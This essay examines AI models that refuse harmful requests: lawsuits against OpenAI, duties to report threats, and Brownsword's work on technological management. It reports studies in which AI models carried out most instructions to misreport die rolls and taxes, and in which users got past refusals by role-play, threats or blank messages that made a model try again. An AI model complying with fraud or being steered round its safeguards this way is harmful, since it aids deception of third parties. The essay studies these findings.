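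Nelson's parents cite a California law under which an AI company can no longer escape liability by claiming that its chatbot caused the harm autonomously. They still have to prove that OpenAI's product caused their son's death.

The number of cases is growing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight new suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in a single week of October 2026. If plaintiffs start winning, companies will have a strong reason to refuse more requests. A bereaved family can sue over an answer that a chatbot should not have given, but a toxicologist who doesn't get an answer will probably just complain. So courts would see many cases where a chatbot should have refused and very few where it refused wrongly, even though wrongful refusals can be far more common.

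Plaintiffs also disagree about what a safe tool would do. Michael Lines, who survived a suicide attempt, wants a court to make OpenAI end conversations about self-harm automatically, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026). OpenAI says it trains its models to guide such users toward help. Ending the conversation would prevent a harmful answer, but it could cut off somebody in distress. Refusal is much safer when a user wants to poison someone than when a user may need to talk.

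### Refusal required by law

The European Union is making some refusals compulsory. From 2 December 2026, an amendment to its AI Act will ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. When the European Parliament proposed the ban in March 2026, it exempted systems with effective safety measures to stop users making such images. Under that proposal, a company could sell a general image generator only if it reliably refused these requests.

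A regulator can enforce a ban like this before anyone has suffered, while a plaintiff has to wait for an injury and then prove its cause. False refusals under this ban also do little harm. A program can't tell from a photograph whether the person in it has consented, but it can refuse to make sexual images of any recognisable person, and few people would have a good reason to object.

Europe has also largely settled the question OpenAI raised in Florida. A new product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, expressly counts software as a product.

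### Must a tool that refuses also report?

In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 in British Columbia, and then killed herself. Five of the dead were students at the local secondary school. OpenAI has acknowledged that it flagged and banned her ChatGPT account in 2025 for misuse connected with violence, and that she got round the ban by opening a second account. It had considered telling the police but decided that her activity did not show "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Family of 12-year-old Tumbler Ridge shooting victim files civil claim against OpenAI* (2026).

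What OpenAI's staff believed at the time is in dispute. British Columbia sued the company in September 2026, claiming that reviewers read the conversations, found a credible risk and recommended contacting the authorities, but that the company's leaders declined (Tom's Hardware, *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The mother of a badly wounded girl has said that 12 employees wanted to contact the Canadian authorities (CityNews, *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California*, 2026). No court has tested these claims. OpenAI defended its decision partly on privacy grounds, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police.

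The case for a duty to warn is strong if the province's account is right. Banning one account left Van Rootselaar able to use another, just as fitting an interlock to one car leaves a driver able to use a second. OpenAI had Van Rootselaar's name and email address, and its privacy policy allowed but did not require it to give personal data to the authorities to protect the public. Calling them would have taken the company little effort.

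Therapists in California already have a comparable duty. In Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), the state's supreme court ruled that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. But a therapist knows the patient and has usually heard a threat against a particular person, whereas an AI company has only text from a stranger, who may be writing fiction.

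Tarasoff also shows that reporting a threat may not prevent harm. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned the patient and let him go, and he later killed the woman he had threatened. British Columbia's lawyers assert that one call to the police could have prevented the shooting, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. It might have, but nobody can know what the police would have done with the information eight months before the attack.

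That delay also shows why it is hard to choose a threshold. A company that reports only imminent violence will not report most plans that are still months away. If it reports every violent conversation, few of which are genuine threats, it will send the police after novelists and frightened teenagers. Some people who want help with violent thoughts would stop talking about them. A company that could lose a lawsuit for staying silent, but never for reporting, would probably report far too much.

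A narrower duty would avoid much of this. The law could require a company to report a threat only when trained people have read the conversation and judged the threat credible, even if it is not yet imminent. But a company could avoid this duty by not having anyone read the conversations. American law has a similar gap for child sexual abuse material, since online services must report what they know about but do not have to look for it. Lawmakers who want warnings would therefore have to require some review, which means accepting that strangers will read some private conversations.

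Warning a child's parents is easier to justify than reporting to the police, because parents are already responsible for their child and a mistaken warning usually does less damage. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, allege that 23 days before he died he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life, and that OpenAI told neither them nor the authorities, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). Some children are in danger from their parents, so even a duty to warn parents would need some human judgement.

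### Leaving the dishonest part to the machine

Refusing and reporting both depend on somebody asking for something recognisably wrong, but people who give a job to a machine can sometimes get a dishonest result without explicitly asking for it.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when they delegate a task to a machine. Participants saw the results of ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could make more money by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine do it, and instructed it by writing a rule for each possible roll, choosing a set of example reports to train it on, or setting a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

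| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| Machine, with a rule for each roll | About 75% |
| Machine, trained on chosen examples | About 50% |
| Machine, with a goal set on a dial | About 15% |

The researchers assigned 597 people to these conditions at random. A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results among those who delegated. With tiny stakes, most people who had to spell out the lie didn't tell it, while most of those who could just ask for profit did.

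This also matters for legal responsibility. Someone who writes "if the roll is 2, report 6" has left clear evidence of his intent. But if he only turns a dial towards profit, he can claim that he never expected the machine to lie, and a prosecutor would find that hard to disprove. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding designs like the dial. A machine could instead require the user to say yes or no to reporting false numbers.

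In another experiment, which used die rolls, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human and machine agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear sign that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. In a similar experiment, agents declared someone's earnings for a tax that went to the Red Cross. In both experiments, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 95% of these instructions with the die rolls and about 60% with the taxes.

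The researchers then added warnings for the AI models, ranging from a mild statement that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity to a flat prohibition on misreporting. Most warnings reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. The prohibition worked best, especially when it came at the end of the user's instructions instead of the system's general ones. This is awkward for companies, which would much prefer a general rule to a separate prohibition for every kind of fraud. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all old by late 2026, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

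A clerk who won't falsify a tax return makes the fraud harder, and if she goes along, she shares the blame. A machine can't share the blame in this way. When a company replaces the clerk with a machine that doesn't refuse, the employer who wanted the fraud is as guilty as before but no longer needs a second person to agree. A guardrail restores some of that difficulty, and the machine's maker decides how much.

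### Are some gaps in responsibility welcome?

Many philosophers worry about responsibility gaps, in which a machine causes harm but cannot be morally responsible for it, and no human seems to be responsible either. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher argues that people should welcome some of these gaps.

Danaher's argument concerns tragic choices, in which two moral obligations conflict and any decision leaves something wrong. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients faces such a choice. She can pretend it isn't tragic, pass it to somebody else, or make it and live with the guilt. Passing it on usually just moves the distress to another person. Danaher's example is the moderators who review violent and abusive Facebook posts so that other people don't have to see them. A machine could make such decisions without suffering, but people get the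 full benefit only if they don't look for a human to blame.

Danaher limits this to tragic choices and to machines that people have good reason to trust. He also considers the objection, taken from the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, that whoever hands over a decision remains responsible for what follows. He replies that it may often be unfair to blame anyone for the outcome of a tragic choice, so there may be no blame to pass on.

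Most refusals are not tragic. A model that declines to help a man poison his wife leaves no obligation unmet, so Danaher's argument does not excuse the company if the model helps him.

The choice of how cautious to make a model is closer to what Danaher has in mind. A setting that turns away fewer toxicologists also helps more poisoners, so some people will have a fair complaint either way. But managers and engineers make that choice with plenty of time to think and a financial interest in the answer. Danaher accepts that companies could use his argument to dodge responsibility. He asks for open discussion before anyone delegates a tragic choice, and a company that keeps its settings secret doesn't meet that condition.

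His argument works best for the people who read flagged conversations. Deciding whether to report a stranger can be a tragic choice, since people may die if the employee stays silent, and a report may bring armed police to the home of an innocent person in distress. Employees who make this decision every day might reasonably want a machine to do it. But the machine would have to be reliable, and these systems are least reliable at judging a stranger's intentions from text.

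Danaher suggests that social insurance funds could compensate people when delegation causes serious and unexpected harm, without making any individual liable. A fund could pay families sooner than a lawsuit would. If AI companies paid into it according to how often their safeguards failed, they would still have a reason to improve those safeguards. It could also cover the new school in Tumbler Ridge that British Columbia wants OpenAI to pay for. But the province and the families have also asked why nobody called the police, and only the people who decided not to call can tell them.

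## Does blocking wrongdoing change people's character?

Suppose the man with the softening beam has swung at his neighbours for years without hurting anyone, and then picks up a beam that stays hard. He may have lost the habit of violence, because it never got him anything. Or he may be more dangerous than a man who has always lived with ordinary wood, because he never had to learn restraint. Hick would probably expect this, since he thought people become good by dealing with real difficulties. A third possibility is that he is as violent as he would have been anyway, because the soft beams changed only what he could do.

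All three accounts predict that nobody gets hurt while the block is in place. They differ about what happens after somebody removes it. If blocking builds good habits, people who have lived with a block will do less wrong than similar people who never had one. If it keeps them from learning restraint, they will do more. If it changes only their conduct, the two groups will behave alike.

Ignition interlocks come close to such a test. In most of the older research, drivers reoffended about as often after the interlock was removed as other offenders did, which fits the third account. But an average can hide differences between people, since a block might improve some and make others worse. Good conduct can also have other causes, such as a driver's fear of getting another interlock.

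### The forbidden toy

Psychologists have studied a small version of this question with children and toys. *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior* (Aronson and Carlsmith, 1963) starts from the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people dislike having two conflicting thoughts and will change one to remove the discomfort. A child who wants a toy but isn't playing with it has two such thoughts. A frightening threat from an adult explains why he is holding back, but a mild one explains much less, so he may decide that he never liked the toy much.

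They tested 22 children, aged about four, at the Harvard Preschool. Each child ranked five toys by choosing between them in pairs. The experimenter put the child's second favourite on a table, told the child not to play with it, and left the room for ten minutes. In the mild version, the experimenter said he would be annoyed if the child disobeyed. In the severe version, he said he would be very angry, would take all his toys home and never come back, and would think the child was just a baby. Each child went through both versions, about 45 days apart. No child played with the forbidden toy, and afterwards they ranked all five again.

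Several weeks later the experimenter repeated the procedure with half of the children, but this time he made no threat and took the toy with him when he left.

| What kept the child from the toy | Liked it more afterwards | No change | Liked it less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild threat | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Severe threat | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| The experimenter took it away | 7 | 4 | 0 |

The condition in the last row is the closest to a softened beam, because the children could not have played with the toy whatever they decided. No child in that group came to like the toy less. Children who obeyed a mild threat had to find their own reason for leaving the toy alone, which children with no toy in the room didn't need. The result counts against the idea that blocking an act teaches people not to want it.

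The experiment doesn't show that blocking access to a toy makes children want it more. Aronson and Carlsmith thought the children ranked the toy higher because the experimenter had drawn attention to it, or because they had grown bored with the other four. The groups were also small, and the children whose toy disappeared had already been through both threats. Playing with a toy also isn't wrong in itself, so a child who stops wanting one hasn't obviously become a better person.

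The evidence on whether the change lasts is mixed. When the children came back after about 45 days, five of the 11 who had first received the mild threat ranked the toy lower than before, and one ranked it higher. Among those who had first received the severe threat, two ranked it lower and three ranked it higher. With so few children, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Jonathan Freedman's *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965) came closer to testing the three accounts, because he recorded what children did when the threat was gone. He forbade them to play with a very desirable toy, under either a mild or a severe threat, and left them alone with it. Several weeks later, he gave those who had obeyed another chance to play with it, with no threat. Those who had obeyed the mild threat were less likely to play with it than those who had obeyed the severe one.

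In 1973 Mark Lepper reported that children who had obeyed a mild threat against playing with a toy cheated less in a game three weeks later than children who had obeyed a severe one. Resisting a different temptation looks more like a change of character than a lower opinion of one toy. But a later experiment, which tempted children to turn round and look at toys behind their backs, did not find the expected difference between children who had earlier been given mild and severe demands.

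Age may matter too. *Psychological Reactance*, a textbook chapter, describes a 1974 experiment by Allen and Allen in which an adult told children not to play with a toy but didn't explain why. Preschoolers then ranked the toy lower, but fourth graders ranked it higher. Psychologists call the older children's response reactance, the urge to reassert a threatened freedom. If a few years' difference in age can reverse the result, adults may not respond to a refusing tool the way four-year-olds respond to a mild threat.

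### Threats, minimums and impossibility

A threat leaves people free to choose, which seems essential to the change that Aronson and Carlsmith found. *Decision freedom as a determinant of the role of incentive magnitude* reports two experiments on rewards instead of threats, where a small incentive for going against one's own opinion can change that opinion. The incentive had this effect only when people learned what it was while they were still free to refuse, not after they had committed themselves.

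If the same is true of wrongdoing, people will learn very little from a perfect block, because it leaves them nothing to decide. They might learn more from a weak obstacle. The speed assistance in European cars warns a driver but lets him overrule it, so a driver who slows down has chosen to. He might come to see himself as someone who keeps to the limit, though nobody has shown that this happens. Also, only people who heed a weak obstacle learn from it. All the children obeyed the mild threat, but if a beam only buzzed when somebody swung it at a neighbour, many people would ignore the buzz and injure someone.

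Most tools that refuse to be used for harm block only some ways of doing it. A drunk man whose own car won't start could still drive his wife's, so if he walks home he has shown some restraint.

A forced minimum rules out the worst choices and leaves the better ones open. Falk and Kosfeld (2006) studied one in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, using a game between a principal and an agent. The agent had 120 points and could give some to the principal, who received double that amount. Before the agent chose, the principal could either leave him free or force him to give at least a small amount. A purely selfish agent would give nothing if left free, so any minimum ought to help the principal.

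Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum. A low minimum could therefore leave the principal worse off than trusting the agent, while a high enough one forced agents to give enough to make up for the lost goodwill. Falk and Kosfeld call this loss a hidden cost of control. Their finding suggests that people blocked by a refusing tool may become less considerate in whatever the block does not cover. For example, an employee whose computer stops him from copying confidential files might stop reporting the security problems he notices.

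Later experiments make this look less serious. *Hidden Costs of Control: Three Repetitions and an Extension* repeated the low and medium minimums with 364 students, and its results largely conflicted with the original. Hidden costs did appear, but they were mostly small and usually didn't cancel out the benefit of control. When the students answered Falk and Kosfeld's questions about how hard they would work in imaginary jobs, their answers resembled the original ones. People may expect to resent control more than their behaviour shows.

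People's resentment also depends on what they think the control implies about them. In another experiment, where the players had informal agreements, a minimum had this hidden drawback when it bound only one player, but not when it bound both. A sensor in every new car might therefore cause less ill will than a court-ordered interlock, which singles out one driver as untrustworthy.

None of these games shows whether control changes character. The experimenters did not keep the minimum in place for months and then lift it to see whether the agents had become meaner. An agent who gives less to someone who distrusts him may also be just as generous to everyone else as before.

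### What people do when an AI refuses

Researchers who study AI models have the advantage of observing people as they meet real refusals. These models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse one user and answer another who asks almost the same thing. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) compared such cases in old conversation logs to estimate the effect of the refusal itself. The logs covered 15 models, mostly from 2023 to 2025, and the analysis focused on requests that a moderation program had rated as at least slightly risky.

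Kireyev had enough data for a precise estimate in 13 groups of conversations. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by between 3 and 17 percentage points. Refusals had no clear effect in the other six. The logs don't record why a user stopped writing. The user may have given up, gone to another chatbot or reconsidered the request.

Users who stayed after a refusal mostly kept pressing. An AI model sorted 3,046 of their follow-up messages. Of those that weren't blank, 58% repeated or rephrased the request. People often refine a request after a good answer too, so this figure alone doesn't prove stubbornness. Attempts to manipulate the model, for example by threatening it or telling it to play a character, are stronger evidence. They made up another 20% of messages after a refusal, but only 6.5% after the model had complied.

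In one group of conversations with GPT-3.5, 41% of the messages after a refusal were blank. A blank message made the model try again, and it often then produced what it had refused to. These users may have learned that it is worth trying again after a refusal. If so, a block that sometimes fails could make people better at evasion, which none of the three accounts predicts. Kireyev warns, however, that many users in these logs were enthusiasts and testers, who are more likely than most people to probe a model's limits.

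Some people who rephrase a request have a harmless purpose and are right to persist. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by giving 480 people prepared questions and assigning a motive to imagine for each, such as collecting classic jokes for a light-hearted book or looking for jokes to turn against a particular group. Participants preferred a full answer whichever motive they had. They disliked flat refusals most. Compared with flat refusals, vague answers without usable details cut negative reactions by more than half.

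Participants acting out a malicious motive took refusals worse than those acting out a harmless one, though they might be expected to take them better if refusals prompted second thoughts. The kind of answer participants saw did predict what they considered ethically appropriate, even after the researchers allowed for motive, which suggests that refusals could influence moral views. But the participants were only playing a role in single exchanges, so they had no bad intention of their own to reconsider, and the researchers did not check whether their views lasted.

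People dislike refusals even when they have nothing to do with harm, so annoyance at a refusal is not a sign of bad character. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions with prepared answers. Some answers were true, some were false, and some were refusals. For part of the group, the refusals came with an explanation that the AI had found too little or conflicting information. People were less satisfied with the refusals than with the false answers, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. When two of the 18 answers were refusals, an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When four were refusals, it made no clear difference.

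The best evidence of reconsideration comes from a few interviews. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 people about refusals in mental health conversations and interviewed six users and ten professionals. One user had been angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided it had done the right thing. Another felt "kind of betrayed" when the chatbot refused to help in an online quarrel. That user came to accept that it was trying to be safe, but still felt that nobody could help. A third went to Google's Gemini instead.

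The survey supports the same conclusion. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, people rated the refusals they considered an average of 3.49 for short-term effects and 4.07 for long-term effects. These ratings are opinions and don't measure how anyone changed. Most of the users were also looking for comfort or advice, so when they changed their minds, it was usually about whether the chatbot had treated them well and seldom about whether they had been about to do something wrong.

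### Moral deskilling

The worry that people may never learn restraint has a more general form in the philosophy of technology. Green's *Artificial Intelligence Decision Making and Moral Deskilling* defines moral deskilling as losing skill at making moral decisions through lack of experience and practice, and credits the idea to a 2015 paper by the philosopher Shannon Vallor. On this view, good judgement takes practice, as playing the violin does. A person has to notice what matters in a situation, work out what to do about it, and care enough to do it. If machines make moral decisions for her, she gets less practice at all three.

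Vallor's argument applies only partly to tools that refuse. A refusal takes away one option, but the user still has to decide what to do next. How much practice she loses depends on what the tool blocks. Hardly anyone is tempted to make nerve gas, so a model that refuses to help with it takes away almost no practice. But people face small temptations every week, such as speeding when they are late or passing off someone else's work as their own. Tools that blocked all of these would remove much of the practice that Vallor argues people need.

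Some critics think the greater danger is to institutions. For example, a bank whose software blocks improper payments might stop training its staff to question them, and then have nobody to notice when the software is wrong. This could happen even if every employee's character stayed the same.

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether tools that refuse harmful requests cause moral deskilling. The closest evidence concerns other skills. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported that doctors in Poland found precancerous growths in 28% of the colonoscopies they did without AI before they began using an AI detector, and in 22% of those they did without it afterwards. That suggests a skill can fade when a machine takes over part of the work, although the doctors were not assigned to use AI at random. Spotting growths is also very different from resisting temptation. The die-roll experiments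 of Köbis and colleagues did measure honesty, but only while people were delegating to a machine, not after they went back to reporting for themselves.

The time spans are also far too short. The toy experiments followed children for a few weeks after a single prohibition, and the control games and AI experiments mostly covered one session. The interlock trials lasted years, but their subjects were adults who had already offended several times. None of these studies followed people who grew up with refusing tools. Vallor's argument gives most reason to worry about them, because a child might encounter a tool's refusal before practising restraint, whereas an adult has usually had decades of practice.

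Comparing children who had such tools with children who didn't would not settle the question, because parents who install filters probably differ from other parents in many ways. A fair test would assign the tools at random, as the Maryland trials assigned interlocks, leave them in place for years, and then remove them and see how the children behaved. It would also have to include temptations the tools had never covered, because a teenager might stop cheating on the kind of homework her software used to check without becoming more honest in general.

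## What is lost when wrongdoing becomes impossible?

Even if such a test showed that tools that refuse harmful uses did no harm to anybody's character, some legal scholars would still think that a society that made wrongdoing impossible had given up something important. Their worry resembles C. S. Lewis's, but it doesn't depend on God or on his claim that freedom of the will would be void. People in such a society might choose their own intentions and never injure or rob one another. But they would have no alternative, and on this view a moral person behaves well because she sees that the alternative is wrong.

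### Rules that people can break

Roger Brownsword, a law professor at King's College London, has done most to develop this argument. He uses the term "technological management" for regulation by design that makes a prohibited act impossible rather than just punishable. SCL's *Regulating Technologies* (2009), an account of one of his lectures, illustrates the difference with seat belts. Other people can pressure a driver to wear one, the law can punish her if she doesn't, or a carmaker can build a car that won't move until she fastens it. The first two leave the decision to her. In the third case, she doesn't need a view about seat belts and only has to know that the car won't move without one.

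Brownsword and Harel, in *Law, liberty and technology*, describe this as a change from what people ought to do to what they can do. Their example is a supermarket trolley that nobody can wheel away from the store. A shopper whose trolley stops hasn't obeyed a rule against taking it home. An honest shopper and a thief both leave it behind, so nobody can tell which of them respects other people's property.

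Lucy (2024), in *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, draws a similar contrast using speed limits. A government that publishes a limit and fines people who exceed it assumes that drivers can understand a rule, think about it and control what they do, but it doesn't have to assume any of this if it requires cars to be incapable of speeding. Lucy admits that the second approach looks almost irresistible, since it would save lives and spare the courts much work. People have always used fences and safes in the same way, but networked devices could extend the approach to far more of what people do.

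### The chaplain's objection

Brownsword (2006) took his central objection in *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?* from *A Clockwork Orange*, Anthony Burgess's 1962 novel about a violent teenager called Alex. The state puts Alex through aversion therapy that leaves him unable to commit violence. The prison chaplain complains that Alex is no longer "a creature capable of moral choice". Dr Brodsky, who runs the treatment, replies that he is interested only in cutting crime.

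The treatment troubles the chaplain because it works. He thinks it is better for a person to choose to do wrong than to be conditioned to do right. Brownsword thought this went too far, because it ranks Alex's chance to lead a moral life above his victims' chance to live at all. He proposed a milder version, that it is better for a person to choose to do right, for the right reason, than to be conditioned to do it. Fear and self-interest are not the right reason. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because he is afraid of the police does the right thing, but he would cheat his customers if the police went away.

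Brownsword, in *From Erewhon to AlphaGo*, later connected this with human dignity, which he thinks people express when they freely choose to do the right thing. He concluded that regulators must protect the conditions in which people can develop as moral agents, just as they must protect the conditions for human life. He didn't recommend destroying machines out of fear, as the inhabitants of Erewhon do in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel, but he wanted international agencies to monitor how smart machines affect these conditions.

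In the 2006 article he compared two imaginary communities. On what he called the East coast, regulators use laws, punishment and social pressure, and people like Alex still commit crimes. On the West coast, regulators prevent all wrongdoing by design. Brownsword made the West coast as attractive as he could by supposing that its regulators always try to act morally, but he still couldn't bring himself to choose it. Unlike East coasters, West coasters neither help to decide what the rules will be nor choose whether to keep them.

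These losses are separate, and a refusing tool need not cause both. If voters elected a government that promised alcohol sensors in every car, for example, they would have had a say in the rule even though they could no longer break it. Brownsword would answer that a community whose members have a real say is no longer the West coast. That seems right, but it means part of what makes the West coast unattractive is its government, not its technology.

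Brownsword looked for a compromise between the two. One possibility was to leave people free to offend but use technology to catch every offender. He thought this would leave little room for moral reasons, because nearly everyone would obey out of fear. He contrasted it with Plato's story of the ring of Gyges, which makes its wearer invisible. A man who behaves justly while wearing the ring must have some reason other than the risk of punishment. Another problem with perfect detection is that it would catch a murderer only after the victim was dead.

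Another possibility was to make only the gravest crimes impossible, which would protect people's lives and leave Alex free to get up to minor mischief. But the case for respecting other people is strongest when their lives and safety are at stake, and Brownsword feared that people would find that case harder to understand if nobody could threaten either. He also considered the reverse, blocking petty nuisances and leaving serious crime possible, but doubted that East coasters would accept it.

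He may have given up too soon on blocking only the gravest crimes. People can learn from the smaller injuries they cause and suffer why it matters not to hurt others. A child who has made her brother cry by pushing him over has some idea of why it would be wrong to push him off a roof.

Brownsword's closest example to the softening beam is light armour that nobody can take off. If Alex hits someone wearing it, it feels like hitting a brick wall. He can still decide to attack people, but he can only hurt himself. Brownsword expected East coasters to object that Alex's attacks would hardly count as wrongdoing, and that Alex could not learn to do right unless he could do real wrong. This objection is similar to Hasker's complaint about a moral kindergarten. It has the same limit, because Alex could still do real wrong in ways the armour doesn't prevent, such as stealing from his parents.

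Brownsword's fairest comparison was between a West coast and an East coast that are equally safe, because nearly everyone on the East coast does right for the right reason. He thought the East coast was better, since its people debate moral questions openly and have learned to govern themselves. But this shows only that virtue is worth having when it doesn't make people less safe, and real communities have to decide how many assaults they will tolerate for the sake of it. If people had to choose without knowing who they would be, as in Schoenig's comparison of worlds, most would probably take the armour. Brownsword said he had reached no decisive conclusion.

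### When prevention is acceptable

Thirteen years later he was more accommodating. In *Punitive and preventive justice in an era of profiling, smart prediction*, Beyleveld and Brownsword concluded that a community with moral aspirations should not reject technological management outright. They discuss the 2017 attacks in which terrorists drove into pedestrians on two London bridges. Punishing the drivers could not bring anyone back, but a concrete barrier keeps a van off the pavement whatever its driver intends. Brownsword and Harel repeat the conclusion in their introduction to the same journal issue, though the argument is Beyleveld and Brownsword's.

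Beyleveld and Brownsword took their standard from the American philosopher Alan Gewirth. Whatever a person wants to do, she needs certain things, such as her life and enough peace of mind to carry out a plan. Gewirth argued that she must therefore claim a right to these things, and that she contradicts herself if she denies the same right to others who need them for the same reason. Philosophers dispute both steps, as Beyleveld and Brownsword acknowledge. But even a reader who rejects the proof can accept that people must be alive to make moral choices. A barrier that saves lives therefore also protects people's opportunities to choose well, and the chaplain's objection leaves this out.

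What people lose depends on why they were behaving well. Someone who would never have driven at pedestrians because it is wrong can no longer show that this is her reason. She may also gradually stop thinking of it as a moral question, which Beyleveld and Brownsword thought was the more serious danger, though one a community could guard against with some effort. Someone who held back only out of self-interest loses much less. It is plainly good that a person who would have attacked can't, but others may never find out that he needed to be taught better.

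Beyleveld and Brownsword illustrated the danger with an example from Shannon Vallor, whose work on moral deskilling raises a similar concern. She imagines an ancient Athens whose laws work so smoothly that citizens hardly notice them. They almost never do wrong, but they can't explain why what they do is good. To prevent this, Beyleveld and Brownsword's main condition is that a community should use technological management only if its members still understand why it restricts them, and only in ways that fit the community's moral principles. If people reasonably doubt that a measure protects the basic conditions for acting at all, it should probably be a last resort.

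An ignition interlock easily meets the first condition, because a driver who has had six beers knows why the car won't start. An AI model that declines a request without giving a reason meets it less well. But an explanation may not be enough to preserve people's moral understanding, since they can know the official reason for a rule and never think about it.

Brownsword and Harel also worry that prevention could replace punishment and its lessons. People may learn from a law against theft to respect one another's property even in situations that the law doesn't cover, and they may not learn this from a device that makes theft impossible. But a state can use the device and keep the law. Stealing a car remained a crime after manufacturers fitted immobilisers, and parents could still tell their children that it was wrong. The lesson is more likely to disappear if theft becomes so rare that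 nobody has reason to talk about it.

### A society without private law

Lucy is concerned more with agency than with virtue. On his account, an agent is aware of the world, thinks about how to act in it, and has some control over what he does. Even a man who acts on every impulse can meet this standard. Autonomy requires more, because an autonomous person can step back from his desires and decide which to act on. But he usually needs agency too, because he has to act in the world to carry out most of his decisions.

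To explore how technological management might affect agency, Lucy imagines technology replacing most private law, which covers dealings between people such as contracts, property and injuries. Programs carry out contracts automatically. Geofences, which are electronic boundaries enforced by devices that detect location, keep trespassers off land. Self-driving cars never crash, machines replace surgeons and building inspectors, and a digital register records beyond dispute who owns what.

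If everything else stayed the same, it seems obvious that people would have less agency. They could no longer decide whether to keep a contract, drive carelessly or dispute a registered boundary. Not all of these are opportunities to do wrong. A landlord with an ordinary lease can let a tenant pay late because her child is ill. If a program locks her out when she hasn't paid by the due date, the landlord loses the chance to be kind as well as harsh, unless he allowed for illness when he set the terms.

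People who no longer have to spend an afternoon disputing a boundary might use the time to exercise their agency elsewhere, such as by going fishing or writing a novel. Lucy agrees that this would be an improvement if anyone could guarantee it. He doubts that it will happen, because the companies developing the technology have shown little respect for their users' agency or privacy. This is a reason to distrust those companies, but it doesn't show that agency must shrink. A public body that ran the same systems well might leave people with more to do than before.

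The lost agency might also pass to the machines. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt argues that a system which observes its surroundings through data and acts on what it observes has a kind of agency, even if it only turns on the heating when a room gets cold. Lucy accepts that such systems fit his modest account of agency. But he thinks people and animals matter for their own sake, while these machines are tools that matter only because they are useful. Moving agency from people to machines could therefore be a serious loss even if the total amount of agency stayed the same.

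This is a reasonable answer, but it requires Lucy to say that some agency is worth more than the rest, when he began by asking whether the amount of agency would fall. If it matters whose agency it is, it is natural to ask whether it also matters what people do with it.

### Counting free actions

Lucy's question also assumes that agency comes in amounts. Ronald Dworkin and Charles Taylor, two well-known philosophers, both doubted that anyone could measure freedom in this way. Lucy replies with a method that Hillel Steiner proposed and Ian Carter developed. It divides the number of actions that a person is free to perform by the number that she is either free or unfree to perform:

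freedom = F ÷ (F + U)

A person's freedom score is F/(F + U), where F is the number of actions open to her and U is the number that other people prevent. Someone with eight open actions and two that others block scores 8/10. U includes actions blocked by a wall someone built, but not those blocked by natural obstacles such as mountains.

The method needs rules about what counts as one action. Suppose a woman shoots a hostage-taker. She tenses a finger, pulls a trigger, kills a man and saves four lives. Carter treats this as a single action, because she did everything else by tensing her finger and could have foreseen the results. He also counts kinds of action, so a large bookshop doesn't make its customers thousands of times freer by stocking thousands of books. And he counts only actions that could all happen together. Two people in a tight crowd may each have room to raise an arm, but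 if there isn't room for both arms, he counts only one.

Lucy adapts an example of Carter's with three possible actions: walking down a street, going into a neighbour's premises to take and drink her glass of orange juice, and walking away. One person can do all three, so he scores 3/3. A geofence stops another person from taking the juice, so he scores 2/3. Lucy concludes that the first has more freedom and agency.

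Lucy's example gives the neighbour no score, although the juice is hers. The following calculation, which is not Lucy's, gives her three actions: sitting at home, staying there while the other person passes, and then drinking the juice.

| Situation | Passer-by | Neighbour | Added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No geofence, and he takes the juice | 3/3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| No geofence, and he leaves it alone | 3/3 | 3/3 | 6/6 |
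| Geofence | 2/3 | 3/3 | 5/6 |

Suppose we measure freedom by counting the actions open to both people. If the passer-by is a thief, the geofence removes one action from him but lets the neighbour drink her juice, so the total doesn't change. If he is honest, she was going to drink her juice anyway, so the total falls by one, although the geofence wasn't needed in this case.

Carter's rule about actions that could all happen together changes the result. The passer-by and the neighbour can't both drink the same glass of juice, so the total without a geofence is never more than 5/6. Even if the passer-by is honest, the geofence doesn't change this total, only which of them can have the juice. It would reduce the total if it also kept out a guest whom the neighbour had invited in for a drink, because neither the neighbour nor the guest could then do what both wanted.

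So a count that includes victims gives much less support to the idea that agency must shrink when wrongdoing becomes impossible. The effect is stronger for serious crimes, where the count matches what most people already think. A murderer takes away everything his victim would have done in the rest of her life, while a device that stops him takes away one action.

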